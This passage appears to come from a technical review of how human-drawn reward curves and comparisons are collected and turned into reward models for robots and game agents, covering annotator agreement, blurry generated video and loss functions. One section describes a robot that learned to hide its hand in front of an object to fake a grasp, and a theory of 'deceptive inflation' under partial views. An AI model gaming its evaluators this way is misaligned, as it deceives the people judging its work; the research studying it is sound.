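That may be true, but there is a simpler explanation. If most people hold the line level most of the time, as players did in the AGAIN study, anyone who moves it will disagree with the majority. If the colour keeps changing, those who hold the line level will be the ones who disagree. Pinitas argues that processing both experiments identically rules out such an artefact, but it does not if "level" is the right answer more often in one than in the other. The experiments also used different videos and mostly different people, and Pinitas acknowledges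 that comparing them cannot establish cause. The five researchers also did the colour and pitch tasks, so comparing only their results across tasks would at least have removed the difference in people.

Activity alone is therefore a poor way to choose annotators. A better check for the stacking video would be whether the curve changes at the four moments when something happens.

### Does it matter how soon people rate?

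People who have interacted with a robot know things a recording may not show, such as whether a movement startled them. In *Self-Annotation Methods for Aligning Implicit and Explicit Human Feedback in Human-Robot Interaction* (Zhang, Narcomey and colleagues, 2023), 40 people sat for a robot photographer, then rated recordings of their own encounter. The robot took three photos in each of two sessions. Before each photo, it performed four actions, such as centring the person's face, telling a joke or deliberately looking away.

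People did not draw curves. They rated each action from 1 to 7 on three qualities: how well it served the photography, how socially appropriate it was and how entertaining it was. The researchers varied two parts of the procedure:

- Delay. Everyone rated one session after each photo and the other only after all three photos, with the order varied between people.
- Order. Half the participants rated all three qualities of one action before going on to the next action. The other half rated one quality for every action, then started again with the next quality.

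The longer delay made rating feel harder. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that it was hard to remember what happened rose from 2.08 to 3.15. Ratings of difficulty rose from 2.08 to 2.70, and the work took about 7 per cent longer. The order of rating had a larger effect on time. Rating one quality at a time took 427 seconds per session on average, compared with 279 seconds when rating action by action.

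The delay did not measurably affect how useful the ratings were for training. The researchers trained a model to predict the ratings from people's faces, gaze and head movements, and its error did not differ significantly between procedures. This is only an indirect check of the ratings. The longest delay was a few minutes, and nobody rated the same action twice. The sum of a person's action ratings for a photo agreed moderately well with that person's overall rating, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.68 depending on the quality being rated.

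Rating soon after an encounter therefore saves people effort but interrupts them more. Interruption ratings rose from 2.33 to 2.88 when people rated after every photo, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The delay matters less for people annotating someone else's recordings, because they have no encounter to remember. But the result on order could still apply to them. A team that wants both progress and safety curves might save time by collecting them in one pass, if the interface makes this easy.

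### Tests with a known answer

A direct way to check someone's ratings is to have them rate something with a known answer. *Generating Labels for Regression of Subjective Constructs using Triplet Embeddings* (2019) describes an experiment in which nine people watched a green screen and moved a slider to match its intensity. The researchers controlled the intensity, so they could compare every slider trace with the true signal.

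*Knowing Your Annotator* (Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023) screens annotators with two one-minute tests. In the first, people use a mouse wheel to trace changes in the brightness of a green screen. In the second, they trace the pitch of a tone. The whole trace stays visible as they work. Ten experts from the University of Malta took the tests in a laboratory with identical equipment. The researchers also recruited 25 crowdworkers, who used their own equipment, and kept the ten with the best test scores among those with usable data.

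| Measure | Experts, brightness | Crowdworkers, brightness | Experts, pitch | Crowdworkers, pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDA | 0.09 | −0.30 | 0.20 | −0.34 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.73 | −0.13 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

An SDA of 0.09 means that the directions matched about 55 per cent of the time, and −0.30 means about 35 per cent. Someone who chose up, down or level at random would match one time in three, so even the best crowdworkers did about as well as guessing. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance matches between two raters, shows the same pattern. Cronbach's alpha, which indicates how consistently a group measures the same thing, is nearly perfect for both groups, so a team that relied on it alone would have missed the low agreement.

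The experts' SDA scores look surprisingly low for such an easy task. Reaction lag may explain some of this. Barthet and colleagues describe no correction for it, and a delayed trace can still be moving the wrong way after the brightness changes direction.

After the known-answer tests, all 20 people rated how engaging 30 one-minute clips of shooting games were. The researchers compared each person's ratings with the median trace of the others in their group who had rated the same clips, and called a person reliable if their average SDA was above 0. The experts averaged 0.30 and the crowdworkers −0.26. Applying the same cut-off to the known-answer tests correctly predicted whether a person would be reliable in 16 of the 20 cases.

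This 80 per cent accuracy is lower than the 95 per cent (19 out of 20) that would have come from accepting every expert and rejecting every crowdworker. The tests classified all ten crowdworkers correctly, as all ten failed both the tests and the engagement task. They classified only six of the ten experts correctly, rejecting three who went on to rate reliably and passing one who narrowly did not. The study shows that known-answer tests can identify people who are rating at random or have faulty equipment, but not that they can rank competent annotators.

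A fairer trial would test experts and crowdworkers in the same setting. Besides more training, the experts had better working conditions and researchers present to answer questions. The crowdworkers' reference trace was also the median of a group that had done no better than guessing on the tests, so even a careful crowdworker might have disagreed with it.

For robot videos, a team could use a simulator to make a known-answer test that is closer to the real task. The simulator provides the exact distance between gripper and block, which gives a correct curve for at least the approach. The green screen tests whether annotators are watching and can use the controls, while a simulated grasp also tests whether they can judge distance in a camera image. Neither tests judgements that have no correct answer, such as how much an awkward grip should count against the robot.

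### Calibrating annotators

Guide lines are the simplest calibration tool, but a line helps only if all annotators know what it stands for, as in the apple game. A team could also put an anchor image beside each line, so annotators can compare the current frame with the image instead of relying on memory. No published work seems to measure how much anchor images improve reward curves.

Showing annotators a plot of their ratings so far might also help, although it did not clearly improve agreement in PAGAN's small comparison of rating tools. A plot that restarts with each video does not help annotators rate consistently across videos. For that, the interface would have to show completed plots from earlier videos, ideally with the frames where the ratings changed direction.

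Practice clips let people learn the controls and settle on a standard before their ratings count. In the photography study, annotating the second session took 24 per cent less time than annotating the first, so Zhang, Narcomey and colleagues recommend familiarising people with the process early. The time saved doesn't show that people became more accurate. To improve accuracy, annotators need feedback on their practice, for example by seeing the agreed curve after each attempt and discussing the largest differences.

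Teams can also correct the heights of the combined rating curve afterwards. In *A novel method for human bias correction of continuous time annotations*, Booth, Mundnich and Narayanan (2018) asked people for extra comparisons between selected parts of a recording and used the resulting ranking to warp the curve. *People make mistakes* (Booth and Narayanan, 2024) describes a later test on violence in films, where a method using such comparisons reached a Spearman rank correlation of 0.95 for summarised ratings, compared with 0.15 for a baseline. The improvement is large, but it may not carry over from film violence to robot progress, and the comparisons add work.

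Before choosing a remedy, a team needs to know whether its annotators disagree with each other or are individually inconsistent. It can find out by having several people sketch rewards for the same clips, and by having the same person sketch some clips again in a later session. Collecting 100 of these extra sketches for the stacking task would have increased the sketching work by about 8 per cent.

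| Result | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| High correlation with other people but low concordance | Different scales | Convert each person's heights with anchor images |
| Repeated clips get steadily higher or lower ratings | Drift | Show the anchors before every session and convert each session separately |
| Correlation rises sharply when one curve moves earlier or later | Reaction lag | Align the curves in time |
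| Low correlation with other people but high correlation with the person's own repeats | A different view of the task | Clarify the instructions |
| Low correlation even with the person's own repeats | Inattention, unclear footage or poor judgement | Check the footage, then give more practice or replace the annotator |

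## What does low-resolution footage do to the feedback?

Clear instructions and practice help only if annotators can see what they are rating. In the apple game, contractors often couldn't see this clearly. The generated video that Rahtz and colleagues showed them was 96 by 72 pixels. This is the best-documented case of people drawing reward curves over poor footage.

### Apples that shimmered and vanished

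The learned simulator made two main kinds of error. Apples flickered in and out of view as the agent moved, and in long sequences the whole scene sometimes became a jumble of colours.

The shimmering may arise because Rahtz and colleagues trained the simulator to minimise the squared difference between predicted and real pixels. If an apple is equally likely to be in either of two places, a half-transparent apple in both has a lower expected error than a solid apple in one. The simulator also had no information about anything that had not yet appeared in a frame. If the first frame did not show the red blocks, the simulator put blocks in arbitrary places, so the researchers started the agent where it would probably see them at once.

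They warned contractors to expect blur and distortion, asked them to do their best, and gave these rules:

- If a frame is too blurry to tell what is happening, draw 0.
- If an apple has parts missing, is see-through or distorted, or the video is too dark, and you are not sure about it, treat it as absent.

These rules, like the one that counts a reappearing apple as new, suit a reward model that takes one frame at a time as input. Drawing 7.5 over an unrecognisable smear would train the model to reward smears.

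Even when a frame was clear enough to rate, contractors had to judge how far away the apple was. Rahtz and colleagues found that heights varied from sketch to sketch. They attributed this partly to how careful contractors were, but mostly to the difficulty of judging distances consistently, which the video's low fidelity made worse. When they analysed the reward model's mistakes, they first suspected the simulator's poor fidelity. They also thought that precise heights might be hard to draw, and made no firm recommendation.

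### Three causes in one video

The contractors' clips combined few pixels, simulator errors and a first-person view with weak depth cues. The study cannot show how much each contributed.

A rough calculation suggests where the lack of pixels matters. An object of width w at distance d covers about

W × w / (2 × d × tan(θ/2)) pixels

where W is the width of the image in pixels and θ is the camera's horizontal field of view. Suppose the field of view is 90 degrees and an apple is half a metre wide. In an image 96 pixels wide, it covers 2 pixels at 12 metres, 3 at 8 metres, 12 at 2 metres and 24 at 1 metre. A contractor would struggle to tell 8 metres from 12, but could easily tell 1 metre from 2. If these assumptions are roughly right, low resolution mainly blurs the difference between a distant apple and a very distant one. It should matter less near the top of the scale, where the agent's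 bonus for eating depended on the exact height.

DeepMind's USB experiment also suggests that small images can be enough. The policy and the reward model both used images of 84 by 84 pixels, about as many pixels as in the apple game, and the robot still learned to plug in the USB key. But these images came from a real camera on the robot's wrist, close to the action.

Higher resolution would not fix the weak depth cues. The apple behind the gate is larger than the other two. If it is twice as wide, it looks as big at 4 metres as a small one at 2. The contractor has to use other cues to judge its distance, such as where the apple meets the floor.

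Having several people sketch the same approach to an apple in four versions would help separate the causes:

| Version of the video | Compare with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| A. Real game, high resolution | | |
| B. Real game, 96 by 72 pixels | A | Effect of having few pixels |
| C. Learned simulator, 96 by 72 pixels | B | Effect of simulator errors |
| D. Real game, high resolution, with distance marks on the floor | A | Effect of weak depth cues |

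Rahtz and colleagues already had a way to make versions B and C. To inspect the simulator, they ran the same actions from the same starting point in both the game and the simulator.

For versions A, B and D, the game provides the true distance to the apple, so the team can measure each contractor's error. Version C has no true distance, because the simulator predicts pictures and doesn't record where the apple is, so the team would have to measure how closely contractors agree with each other instead. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with a learned simulator of a racing game. The real game's reward function did not apply to generated clips, so the researchers could not use it to simulate human feedback and had to recruit people.

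The frame rate also limits what people can see. The apple game runs at about 60 steps a second, so little can happen between frames. The DeepMind robot footage has only ten frames a second, so a block could bounce for a twentieth of a second without any frame showing the bounce. Neither DeepMind study tested how resolution or frame rate affected the sketches.

### What drawing 0 does to the reward model

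Drawing 0 for blurry frames can make the reward model undervalue clear ones. Suppose contractors draw 7.5 when an apple is close, which becomes 0.75 after rescaling. Of five similar frames, they find one too blurry and give it 0. A model trained to minimise squared error, as this one was, does best by predicting the average if it cannot tell the five frames apart:

(4 × 0.75 + 1 × 0) / 5 = 0.6

The agent would no longer get the bonus for eating, which required a predicted reward of at least 0.7. Even one blurry frame in 14 would bring the average below 0.7. Where clear frames get the top score of 1, more than three in ten frames would have to be blurry to do the same.

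The bias depends on the reward model being unable to distinguish the frames easily. If blurry frames are easy to recognise, the model can learn to give them 0 and the clear ones 0.75. Averaging matters most in borderline cases, where a contractor draws 0 for one frame and 7.5 for the next, although both are about equally blurry.

Even a model that separates the frames perfectly can cause problems, because the agent plans by simulating what will happen. If a simulated apple is clear in one frame and a smear a few frames later, the predicted reward drops from 0.75 to 0, the pattern that the bonus rule counted as eating. The agent could then favour plans in which the simulated apple blurs. Rahtz and colleagues did not report this exploit, but they found that predicted rewards fluctuated as apples shimmered. They did not measure how much the blur rule contributed to the fluctuation.

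For hazards, the bias goes the other way. If four frames beside a cliff edge get −1 and a blurry one gets 0, the average is −0.8, so the edge looks less dangerous than it is. In the apple game, a 0 means the contractor has judged what is in view, so a contractor who cannot see the scene has no basis for giving one. On the robot scale from 0 to 1, drawing 0 for blur would be worse, because 0 is the lowest rating.

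### Leaving frames out, or adding a "cannot tell" key

A team could treat the blurry frame in the example in at least four ways:

| Treatment of the blurry frame | Prediction for similar frames | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Draw 0 | 0.6 | Undervalues clear frames |
| Leave it out of training | 0.75 | The model never learns what to predict for blurry frames |
| Copy the height from neighbouring frames | 0.75 | The model may learn that blur means an apple is close |
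| Press a "cannot tell" key | 0.75 | Extra work, and people may press it too often |

Leaving frames out is the simplest improvement, but it works well only if the blur is unrelated to what the agent is doing. In generated robot videos, the two are often related. *RoboWorld* (2026), which tests robot policies inside a learned simulator, found that scenes were usually stable until the robot touched something, after which objects could fall apart or change shape. Suppose a clip has 100 frames before contact, 5 of them unusable, and 100 after, 40 of them unusable. Leaving out the unusable frames reduces the share that show contact from 50 to 39 per cent, although the reward model most needs to learn about contact.

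A "cannot tell" key leaves the same gaps but records that a person found the frame unreadable. The team can leave those frames out when training the reward model, and train a second output to predict which frames are unreadable. An agent that plans in a learned simulator could then reject plans that end in an unreadable frame instead of giving them a reward of 0. To discourage overuse, the team could include some clear frames and check how often each person presses the key on them.

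People who compare clips have a similar problem. Kazantzidis and colleagues asked users whether each clip was safe and, if both were, which was better or whether they were equal. An answer of "equal" trains the reward model to give both clips the same total reward, so someone who chooses it because one clip is unreadable unintentionally rates that clip. The same can happen with the "no preference" answer in *WorldPhy* (2026), for which people compared 50 pairs of generated robot videos. Both sets of answers need a separate option for clips that a person cannot judge.

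### When generated video is clear but wrong

A blur rule does not help with errors that are sharply rendered. In a generated kitchen scene in *WorldGym* (2025), the stove turned red before the gripper had switched it on. An annotator drawing a progress curve could reasonably mark success at that frame, and the reward model would then learn to reward an action that had not yet worked.

People who rate such a video have to judge whether the robot succeeded at the task and whether the video is faithful to what would really have happened. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, treats these as separate questions. Some rating schemes combine both in one score, so a low score could mean either that the robot did badly or that the simulation was inaccurate. *WorldReward* (2026) collects separate preferences for how well the video follows the commands, how good it looks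 and how natural the motion is. Those ratings are for improving simulators, but a team sketching rewards could also ask about the video and the agent separately.

In *PiL-World*, Ma, Su and colleagues (2026) ran the same policy on a real two-armed robot and in a learned simulator, from the same starting points. Three people judged whether each attempt succeeded. In the generated videos, they also marked the first frame with an obvious error that made the video hard to believe, such as an object that vanished, an arm that jumped, or camera views that contradicted each other. If there was no such error, the last frame was used instead.

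| Task | Success on the real robot | Success in generated video | Average position of the first obvious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cubes | 83.3 per cent | 68.3 per cent | 83.3 per cent of the way through |
| Stacking bowls | 96.7 per cent | 92.5 per cent | 83.9 per cent of the way through |
| Stacking blocks | 50.0 per cent | 33.3 per cent | 43.0 per cent of the way through |

Generated videos had at most 75 frames, so 43 per cent of the way through a full-length block-stacking video is around frame 32. Success required the tower to stay up after the robot had placed the block, so people often had to judge success from frames that came after the video had stopped being believable.

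The success rates were too low in all three tasks, but other simulators err in the opposite direction. For *DreamTrue* (2026), people judged the outcomes of generated robot videos, which the researchers compared with the true results from a conventional simulator. With earlier learned simulators, the relationship was roughly

success rate in generated video = 0.919 × true success rate + 0.087

A policy with a true success rate of 10 per cent appeared to succeed about 18 per cent of the time, because failed grasps looked like completed ones in the videos. At a true rate of 90 per cent, the error was only about 1 percentage point. Weak policies were therefore overrated the most. This is a problem for reward sketching, because early agents fail often and the reward model has to learn to recognise failure.

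Neither study separates people's mistakes from the simulator's. *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026) comes closer by giving real and generated versions of the same clips to one judge, although that judge was an AI model, GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 identified the outcome correctly in 81.6 per cent of the real clips and 64.5 to 66.4 per cent of the generated ones, so it misjudged nearly one clip in five even with no simulator errors involved. A similar test with people would show how much of the disagreement in their sketches comes from the footage.

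Ma and colleagues' error mark could be useful for sketching too. An annotator would mark the first frame where the video stops being believable, and the team would use the curve only up to that point. This adds one decision per clip and keeps the frames before the error. But many clips would lose their endings, so the team would need real recordings to train the reward model to recognise success.

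### A hand in front of the camera

Real or conventionally simulated footage can also mislead people. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared clips to train a robot to grasp an object. The robot instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. A sharper image from the same angle might not have helped, because the hand would still have been in the way.

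Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, provide a theory of why training finds such tricks. In their model, a person who sees only part of the scene considers what might really be happening and judges the clip by its expected value:

judged value = sum over possible situations of (probability the person gives it × its true value)

Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else 0, and an annotator who sees the hand covering the object thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the robot has grasped it. A robot that always holds its hand in front of the object without grasping it gets a judged value of 0.7, but its true value is 0. Another robot tries to grasp the object. It succeeds 60 per cent of the time, with its hand covering the object, and visibly knocks the object over the rest of the time. Its true value is 0.6, but its judged value is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.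 Training on these judgements favours the robot that never grasps anything.

Telling annotators to be suspicious does not solve this. If they lower their estimate to 20 per cent, the fake grasp gets 0.2 and the honest attempt 0.12. Whatever their estimate, the honest attempt gets only 60 per cent as much as the fake. The order changes only if they can tell the two apart, for example with a side camera, in which case the fake gets 0 and the honest attempt 0.6.

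Lang and colleagues call the first robot's behaviour deceptive inflation, because the robot appears to perform better than it does. They also describe overjustification, in which an agent gives up some real value to make a good impression. For example, a robot might grasp the block properly, then waste time turning it towards the camera. They prove that training on partial views leads to at least one of these behaviours whenever the resulting policy is not the best one, assuming that people compare whole episodes, data is unlimited, and a given situation always looks the same. The proof does not cover reward curves, but an annotator who draws 0.7 for a grip that may not exist creates the same incentive.

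### Which camera should annotators see?

A reward model can only learn distinctions that are visible in its own input, so giving annotators a better view does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose real and fake grips look the same from the model's camera, while annotators have a side view and draw 0.9 for real grips and 0.1 for fakes. If 70 of 100 such frames show real grips, the model's best prediction for all of them is the average, 0.66, which the agent can still earn by faking. If it does, and annotators rate another 200 fakes, the prediction falls to 0.29 for real and fake grips alike. The correct labels make faking less rewarding, but they also remove most of the reward for doing the task.

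If annotators see only the model's view, their labels depend only on information the model also receives. The model can then reproduce the labels more easily, but it also learns the annotators' mistakes. If all 100 grips look real, annotators may draw 0.9 for every one, and the model will reward fake grips as highly as real ones.

The best solution is to give the extra information to both. Cabi and colleagues had six cameras on and around their robot, but the agent used only two for lifting and stacking, at 80 by 128 and 96 by 128 pixels, and a third for the cloth. In describing the sketching interface, they don't specify which view annotators had. The reward model also received readings from the arm's sensors, which can help when the camera view is poor. For example, if the fingers have closed completely, there is probably nothing between them.

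A reward model that rates stored recordings can use every camera that was running, even if the policy will later have only one or two. But if an agent plans in a learned simulator, its reward model must work on the images the simulator generates. No camera recorded the generated events, so annotators can see them from another angle only if the simulator generates that view too, as Ma and colleagues' does. Annotators then have to check that the views agree.

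Before collecting many sketches of real recordings, a team can test whether the reward model's view is good enough. The same people could sketch 50 episodes from that view and, on another day, from the best cameras available. They should also sketch some episodes twice from the same view. If the curves differ more between views than between repeats, the frames where they differ show what the reward model's camera is missing. In the stacking video, that might be frame 60, where the gripper closes on the block. A camera aimed at the fingers would probably help more there than higher resolution across the whole image.

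## How do the curves become a reward model?

Training adjusts the reward model's network in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's predictions fit the annotators' sketches. The choice of loss determines which parts of a drawing count. If the loss compares heights, the model is trained to predict 0.6 for a frame drawn at 0.6. If it compares only which moments are drawn higher than others, two people who draw at different heights can train the same model.

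Researchers have used four main kinds of loss. The last works on clicks instead of a curve, but it could also use the rises and falls of a sketch.

| Method | Project | What the predictions have to match | What it assumes about the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Rahtz and colleagues | The height at every frame | A height means the same thing in every video |
| Ranking | Cabi and colleagues | The order of clearly different moments in one episode, and success | The order is right, and success is always in the green band |
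| Local comparison | Ji and Chen | The order of ratings within five seconds | The standard stays the same for five seconds |
| Comparison across marks | *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Whether things got better or worse between two moments | The annotator marks every important change |

### Fitting every height

Regression is the most direct method. If s(x) is the height the annotator drew for frame x, and r(x) is the model's prediction, the loss for that frame is

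(r(x) − s(x))²

Rahtz and colleagues trained an 11-layer image network this way for the apple game. Each training step used 64 frames, each paired with its height on the curve, and 20,000 steps took about an hour on one graphics processor.

When two annotators draw the curve at different heights for the same grip, the model's best prediction is the average. Averaging works well for random errors, which tend to cancel out. Differences in how the annotators use the scale cancel only if both rate the same mix of videos. If a strict annotator rates all the human demonstrations and a generous one rates all the agent's attempts, the model may learn to score the agent's clumsy grips above the demonstrators' good ones.

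Regression was a reasonable choice for the apple game, where written rules fixed the heights and one contractor drew all the curves in each round. Zhang and colleagues also used it in GUIDE, where a network learned to imitate a person's live ratings so that training could continue after the person had stopped. They assumed that ratings follow a fixed function of what the agent sees and does:

rating = H(situation, action)

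This leaves no room for a person whose expectations rise during the session.

Konyushkova and colleagues added unrated recordings to the rated demonstrations and gave every unrated frame a reward of 0. This gives the model training data from a much wider range of situations, including many failures. But some unrated recordings may contain successes, and labelling these 0 lowers the model's predictions for similar frames, as drawing 0 for blurry frames does.

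### Why rare frames need more weight

Most frames in a random video show nothing important. In the first round of the apple game, only about 10 of the 500 clips showed the agent eating an apple. Suppose 2 per cent of all frames are close to an apple, and the curve has a height of 0.8 there. A batch of 64 random frames would contain about one of them. A model that predicted 0 for these frames would add only 0.02 × 0.8² ≈ 0.013 to its average loss, so training would do little to teach it what an apple looks like.

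Rahtz and colleagues therefore sorted the frames into three groups by their height and took a fixed share of each batch from each group.

| Situation | Height after rescaling | Share of each batch |
|---|---|---|
| Close to an apple | 0.7 to 1 | 0.4 |
| Close to a hazard | −1 to −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Neither | −0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 |

About 26 of the 64 frames now show a nearby apple. Ignoring them would add 0.4 × 0.8² ≈ 0.26 to the loss, 20 times as much as before.

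Balancing only repeats existing examples, however. Two per cent of 25,000 rated frames is 500 frames. Over 20,000 batches, the network would train on each of these about 1,000 times, and many would be near-copies from the same few approaches. It could memorise those scenes instead of learning to recognise apples in general. To guard against this, Rahtz and colleagues took the standard precautions of switching off a random tenth of the values at several points in the network during training and penalising large weights.

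Extra weight also shifts the predictions for frames the model finds hard to tell apart. Suppose 100 frames look alike to it. Ten show a nearby apple, at 0.8, and 90 show a distant one, at 0.25. Their average is about 0.31. If 90 per cent of all frames belong to the "neither" group, each nearby-apple frame turns up 60 times as often in training as each distant-apple frame, and the best prediction becomes

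(10 × 60 × 0.8 + 90 × 0.25) / (10 × 60 + 90) ≈ 0.73

A distant apple could then push the prediction past 0.7, the threshold at which the agent's bonus rule treated an apple as close enough to eat. The effect disappears when the model can tell the frames apart, so it matters most in blurry footage. A team that sees too many false alarms could reduce the rare group's share.

### Keeping the order and the success mark

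Cabi and colleagues gave up fitting the heights because their annotators agreed on the order of moments but not on the scale. Their loss compares pairs of frames from the same episode. If the sketch puts one frame more than 0.2 above another, the model's prediction for it must be at least 0.1 higher:

ranking loss = max(0, r(lower frame) − r(higher frame) + 0.1)

This is a hinge loss, which falls to zero and stops changing the model once the condition is met. The loss leaves out pairs whose sketched values differ by 0.2 or less, so small wobbles in the drawn line don't affect training.

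A second hinge loss deals with success:

success loss = max(0, 0.9 − r(x)), if the sketch is above 0.85

success loss = max(0, r(x) − 0.7), if the sketch is below 0.85

Successful frames must therefore score at least 0.9, and all others at most 0.7. The total is

total loss = ranking loss + 10 × success loss

Suppose two annotators rate three frames of the stacking video, and a half-trained model makes the predictions in the last column.

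| Frame | First annotator | Second annotator | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open gripper near the block | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Firm grip | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Finished stack | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.8 |

The heights differ, but both annotators put the frames in the same order, with more than 0.2 between any two of them. Both also put only the last frame above 0.85. The two sketches therefore give exactly the same loss:

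- The first pair costs 0.5 − 0.55 + 0.1 = 0.05, because the predictions are in the right order but too close together.
- The other two pairs cost nothing.
- The finished stack costs 10 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 1.0.
- The two unsuccessful frames cost nothing, because both predictions are below 0.7.

Nearly all of the total loss of 1.05 comes from the finished stack, so the next training steps will mainly raise the prediction for that stack. Predictions of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 would bring the loss to zero for both annotators, which no set of predictions could do with regression.

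The success loss still depends on absolute height. If a third annotator draws the finished stack at 0.8, the sketch tells the model to keep that frame at or below 0.7, with ten times the weight of a ranking error. Combined with the first annotator's sketch, the cost for any prediction between 0.7 and 0.9 is

10 × (0.9 − r) + 10 × (r − 0.7) = 2

The two sketches cancel out, so the model gets no guidance within that range. The green band is meant to prevent this by requiring annotators to agree on only one height, which they can see on the screen as they draw.

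The gap between 0.7 and 0.9 also gives the agent more reason to attempt the last step of a task. In the earlier example, holding the block above its target scored 0.8 and a finished stack scored 0.9, so an arm that dropped the block more than one time in seven earned more reward by waiting. If the model lowers the score for holding to 0.7 and leaves the score after a drop at 0.2, success gains 0.2 per frame and failure loses 0.5. Trying to finish the stack then earns more on average than waiting, as long as the arm drops the block fewer than two times in seven.

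The loss doesn't set the level of predicted reward for an episode in which nothing happens. If the arm waves in empty space and the annotator draws 0.1 throughout, no two frames are more than 0.2 apart, so the only remaining condition is that predictions stay below 0.7. A model that gives every frame 0.6 incurs no penalty. Other episodes help, because they contain similar frames that rank below frames of a grip. But those comparisons only require a gap of 0.1 between predictions, whereas regression would pull the prediction directly towards the annotated 0.1. This matters when the reward model later labels thousands of recordings made for other tasks.

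### Comparing only nearby ratings

Ranking within an episode assumes that the annotator's standard stays the same throughout. Annotators can check this in a 20-second video by scrubbing back, but not when they rate a learning agent live for ten minutes, so Ji and Chen compare only ratings that are close together in time. Their method, Pref-GUIDE, uses the live ratings from GUIDE, each of which belongs to a clip of three images and the agent's actions.

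1. Take ten consecutive ratings, which cover about five seconds.
2. Form every possible pair. Ten ratings give 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs.
3. If two ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the full range, call the pair a tie and label it 0.5. On a scale from −1 to 1, this means a difference of less than 0.1.
4. Otherwise, label the pair 1 if the first clip has the higher rating and 0 if the second does.
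5. Move the window along by one rating and repeat.

The reward model then learns from the pairs with the same formula that Christiano and colleagues used for comparisons between clips, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. If P is the predicted probability that clip A is better than clip B, the loss for a pair with label y is

−y × ln P − (1 − y) × ln(1 − P)

Suppose a person rates three clips within five seconds at 0.2, 0.25 and 0.6. The first two count as a tie, and the third is better than both. Eight minutes later, the person has become stricter and rates three similar clips at −0.2, −0.15 and 0.2. Comparing the clips within each group gives the same labels both times, so the stricter standard does not affect them. Regression would have used 0.2 as the target for both the best clip of the second group and the worst clip of the first.

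The labels also omit the size of a difference, so a rating of 0.6 against 0.45 gets the same label as 0.6 against −0.9. The model can recover some of this information from how often one kind of clip beats another, but only if the ratings are a little inconsistent. If one kind always wins, the loss keeps falling as the predicted gap grows, and the data put no limit on the gap. A hinge loss stops rewarding a wider gap once it reaches 0.1.

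The number of pairs is a poor measure of how much feedback was collected. At two ratings a second, ten minutes give 1,200 ratings and 1,191 windows, or 53,595 pairs. Because the windows overlap, only 10,755 of these pairs are distinct, and all of them come from the same 1,200 ratings. If the software keeps the repeats, a pair of neighbouring ratings counts nine times and a pair at opposite ends of a window counts once. The pairs with the smallest differences then get the most weight, and these are also the pairs whose order is most likely to be reversed by an error in the correction for reaction lag.

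Ties cause a related problem. A person who stops paying attention and leaves the mouse still for five seconds produces 45 ties, each of which trains the model to give two clips the same reward. The rule treats this the same as watching closely and seeing no change. Ji and Chen still found that agents did worse without the tie rule. They used the same window and tie range for everyone, and suggest that a warm-up session could find better settings for each person.

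### Letting the models vote

Pref-GUIDE first trains a separate reward model for each of the 50 people. Ji and Chen then combine them by a vote. For each pair of clips, every model predicts two rewards. It gives one vote to the first clip if it scores higher, none if it scores lower, and half a vote if the two rewards are nearly equal. The new label is the total divided by 50. If 30 models favour clip A, 10 favour B and 10 see a tie, the label is

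(30 + 10 × 0.5) / 50 = 0.70

A final reward model trains on these labels. It matches a label of 0.70 when its rewards for the two clips differ by ln(0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 0.85. If 45 models favour A and 5 favour B, the label is 0.90 and the gap grows to about 2.2. A majority vote would label both pairs 1. Ji and Chen also tried majority-vote labels, but labels that kept the degree of agreement trained better agents.

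Each person's model can vote on clips that the person never saw. This makes voting possible in live training, where everyone watches a different agent. But the votes on those clips are guesses about what the person would have said. Voting also removes only errors that differ from person to person. If most people overrate agents that move fast, a vote among 50 models will repeat the error, and the final model will learn it with more confidence than any of the 50.

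The tie rule is less well defined here than in the first stage. It applies the same 5 per cent threshold to predicted rewards, but the Bradley-Terry formula does not put those rewards on the scale of the mouse window. If one person's model spread its rewards over a range of 10 and another's over a range of 1, the second would produce far more ties.

Ji and Chen counted whose models voted with the winning side. The 15 people with the highest cognitive test scores make up 30 per cent of the group, and their models cast between 29.9 and 31.0 per cent of the winning votes, depending on the game. The models of the 15 people with the lowest scores cast between 29.0 and 30.0 per cent. Ji and Chen take this as a sign that the vote balances everyone's influence. The figures also mean that the low scorers' models sided with the majority almost as often as the others. Either the test scores are a poor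 guide to the quality of a person's comparisons, or the models made similar predictions regardless of who trained them.

Sketching projects could use the same method, but each annotator would need to draw enough sketches to train a model. Most projects also have only a few annotators, so a vote would be coarse. With three people, labels between 0 and 1 could only vary in steps of one sixth.

### Learning from marks of progress and setbacks

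The marking interface from DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team records comparisons directly, so they don't have to be extracted from a curve. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, annotators were told to give a positive mark when the player completed a task or came closer to completing it, and a negative mark for a clear mistake or an irrelevant action. If the task was to put an orange duck on a bedroom shelf, picking up the duck and entering the bedroom each earned a positive mark, while picking up something else or knocking objects over earned a negative one. Annotators also marked the player's answers to questions as right or wrong.

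With each mark, an annotator compares an episode with its own past. The researchers had considered asking people to compare two recordings, but found that open-ended episodes with different rooms and instructions differed too much to compare. They called their loss inter-temporal Bradley-Terry because it applies the Bradley-Terry formula to two moments in the same episode.

The reward model gives each moment a utility U, based on everything that has happened in the episode so far. With σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the loss for an earlier and a later moment is

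−ln σ(U(later) − U(earlier)), if all marks between them are positive

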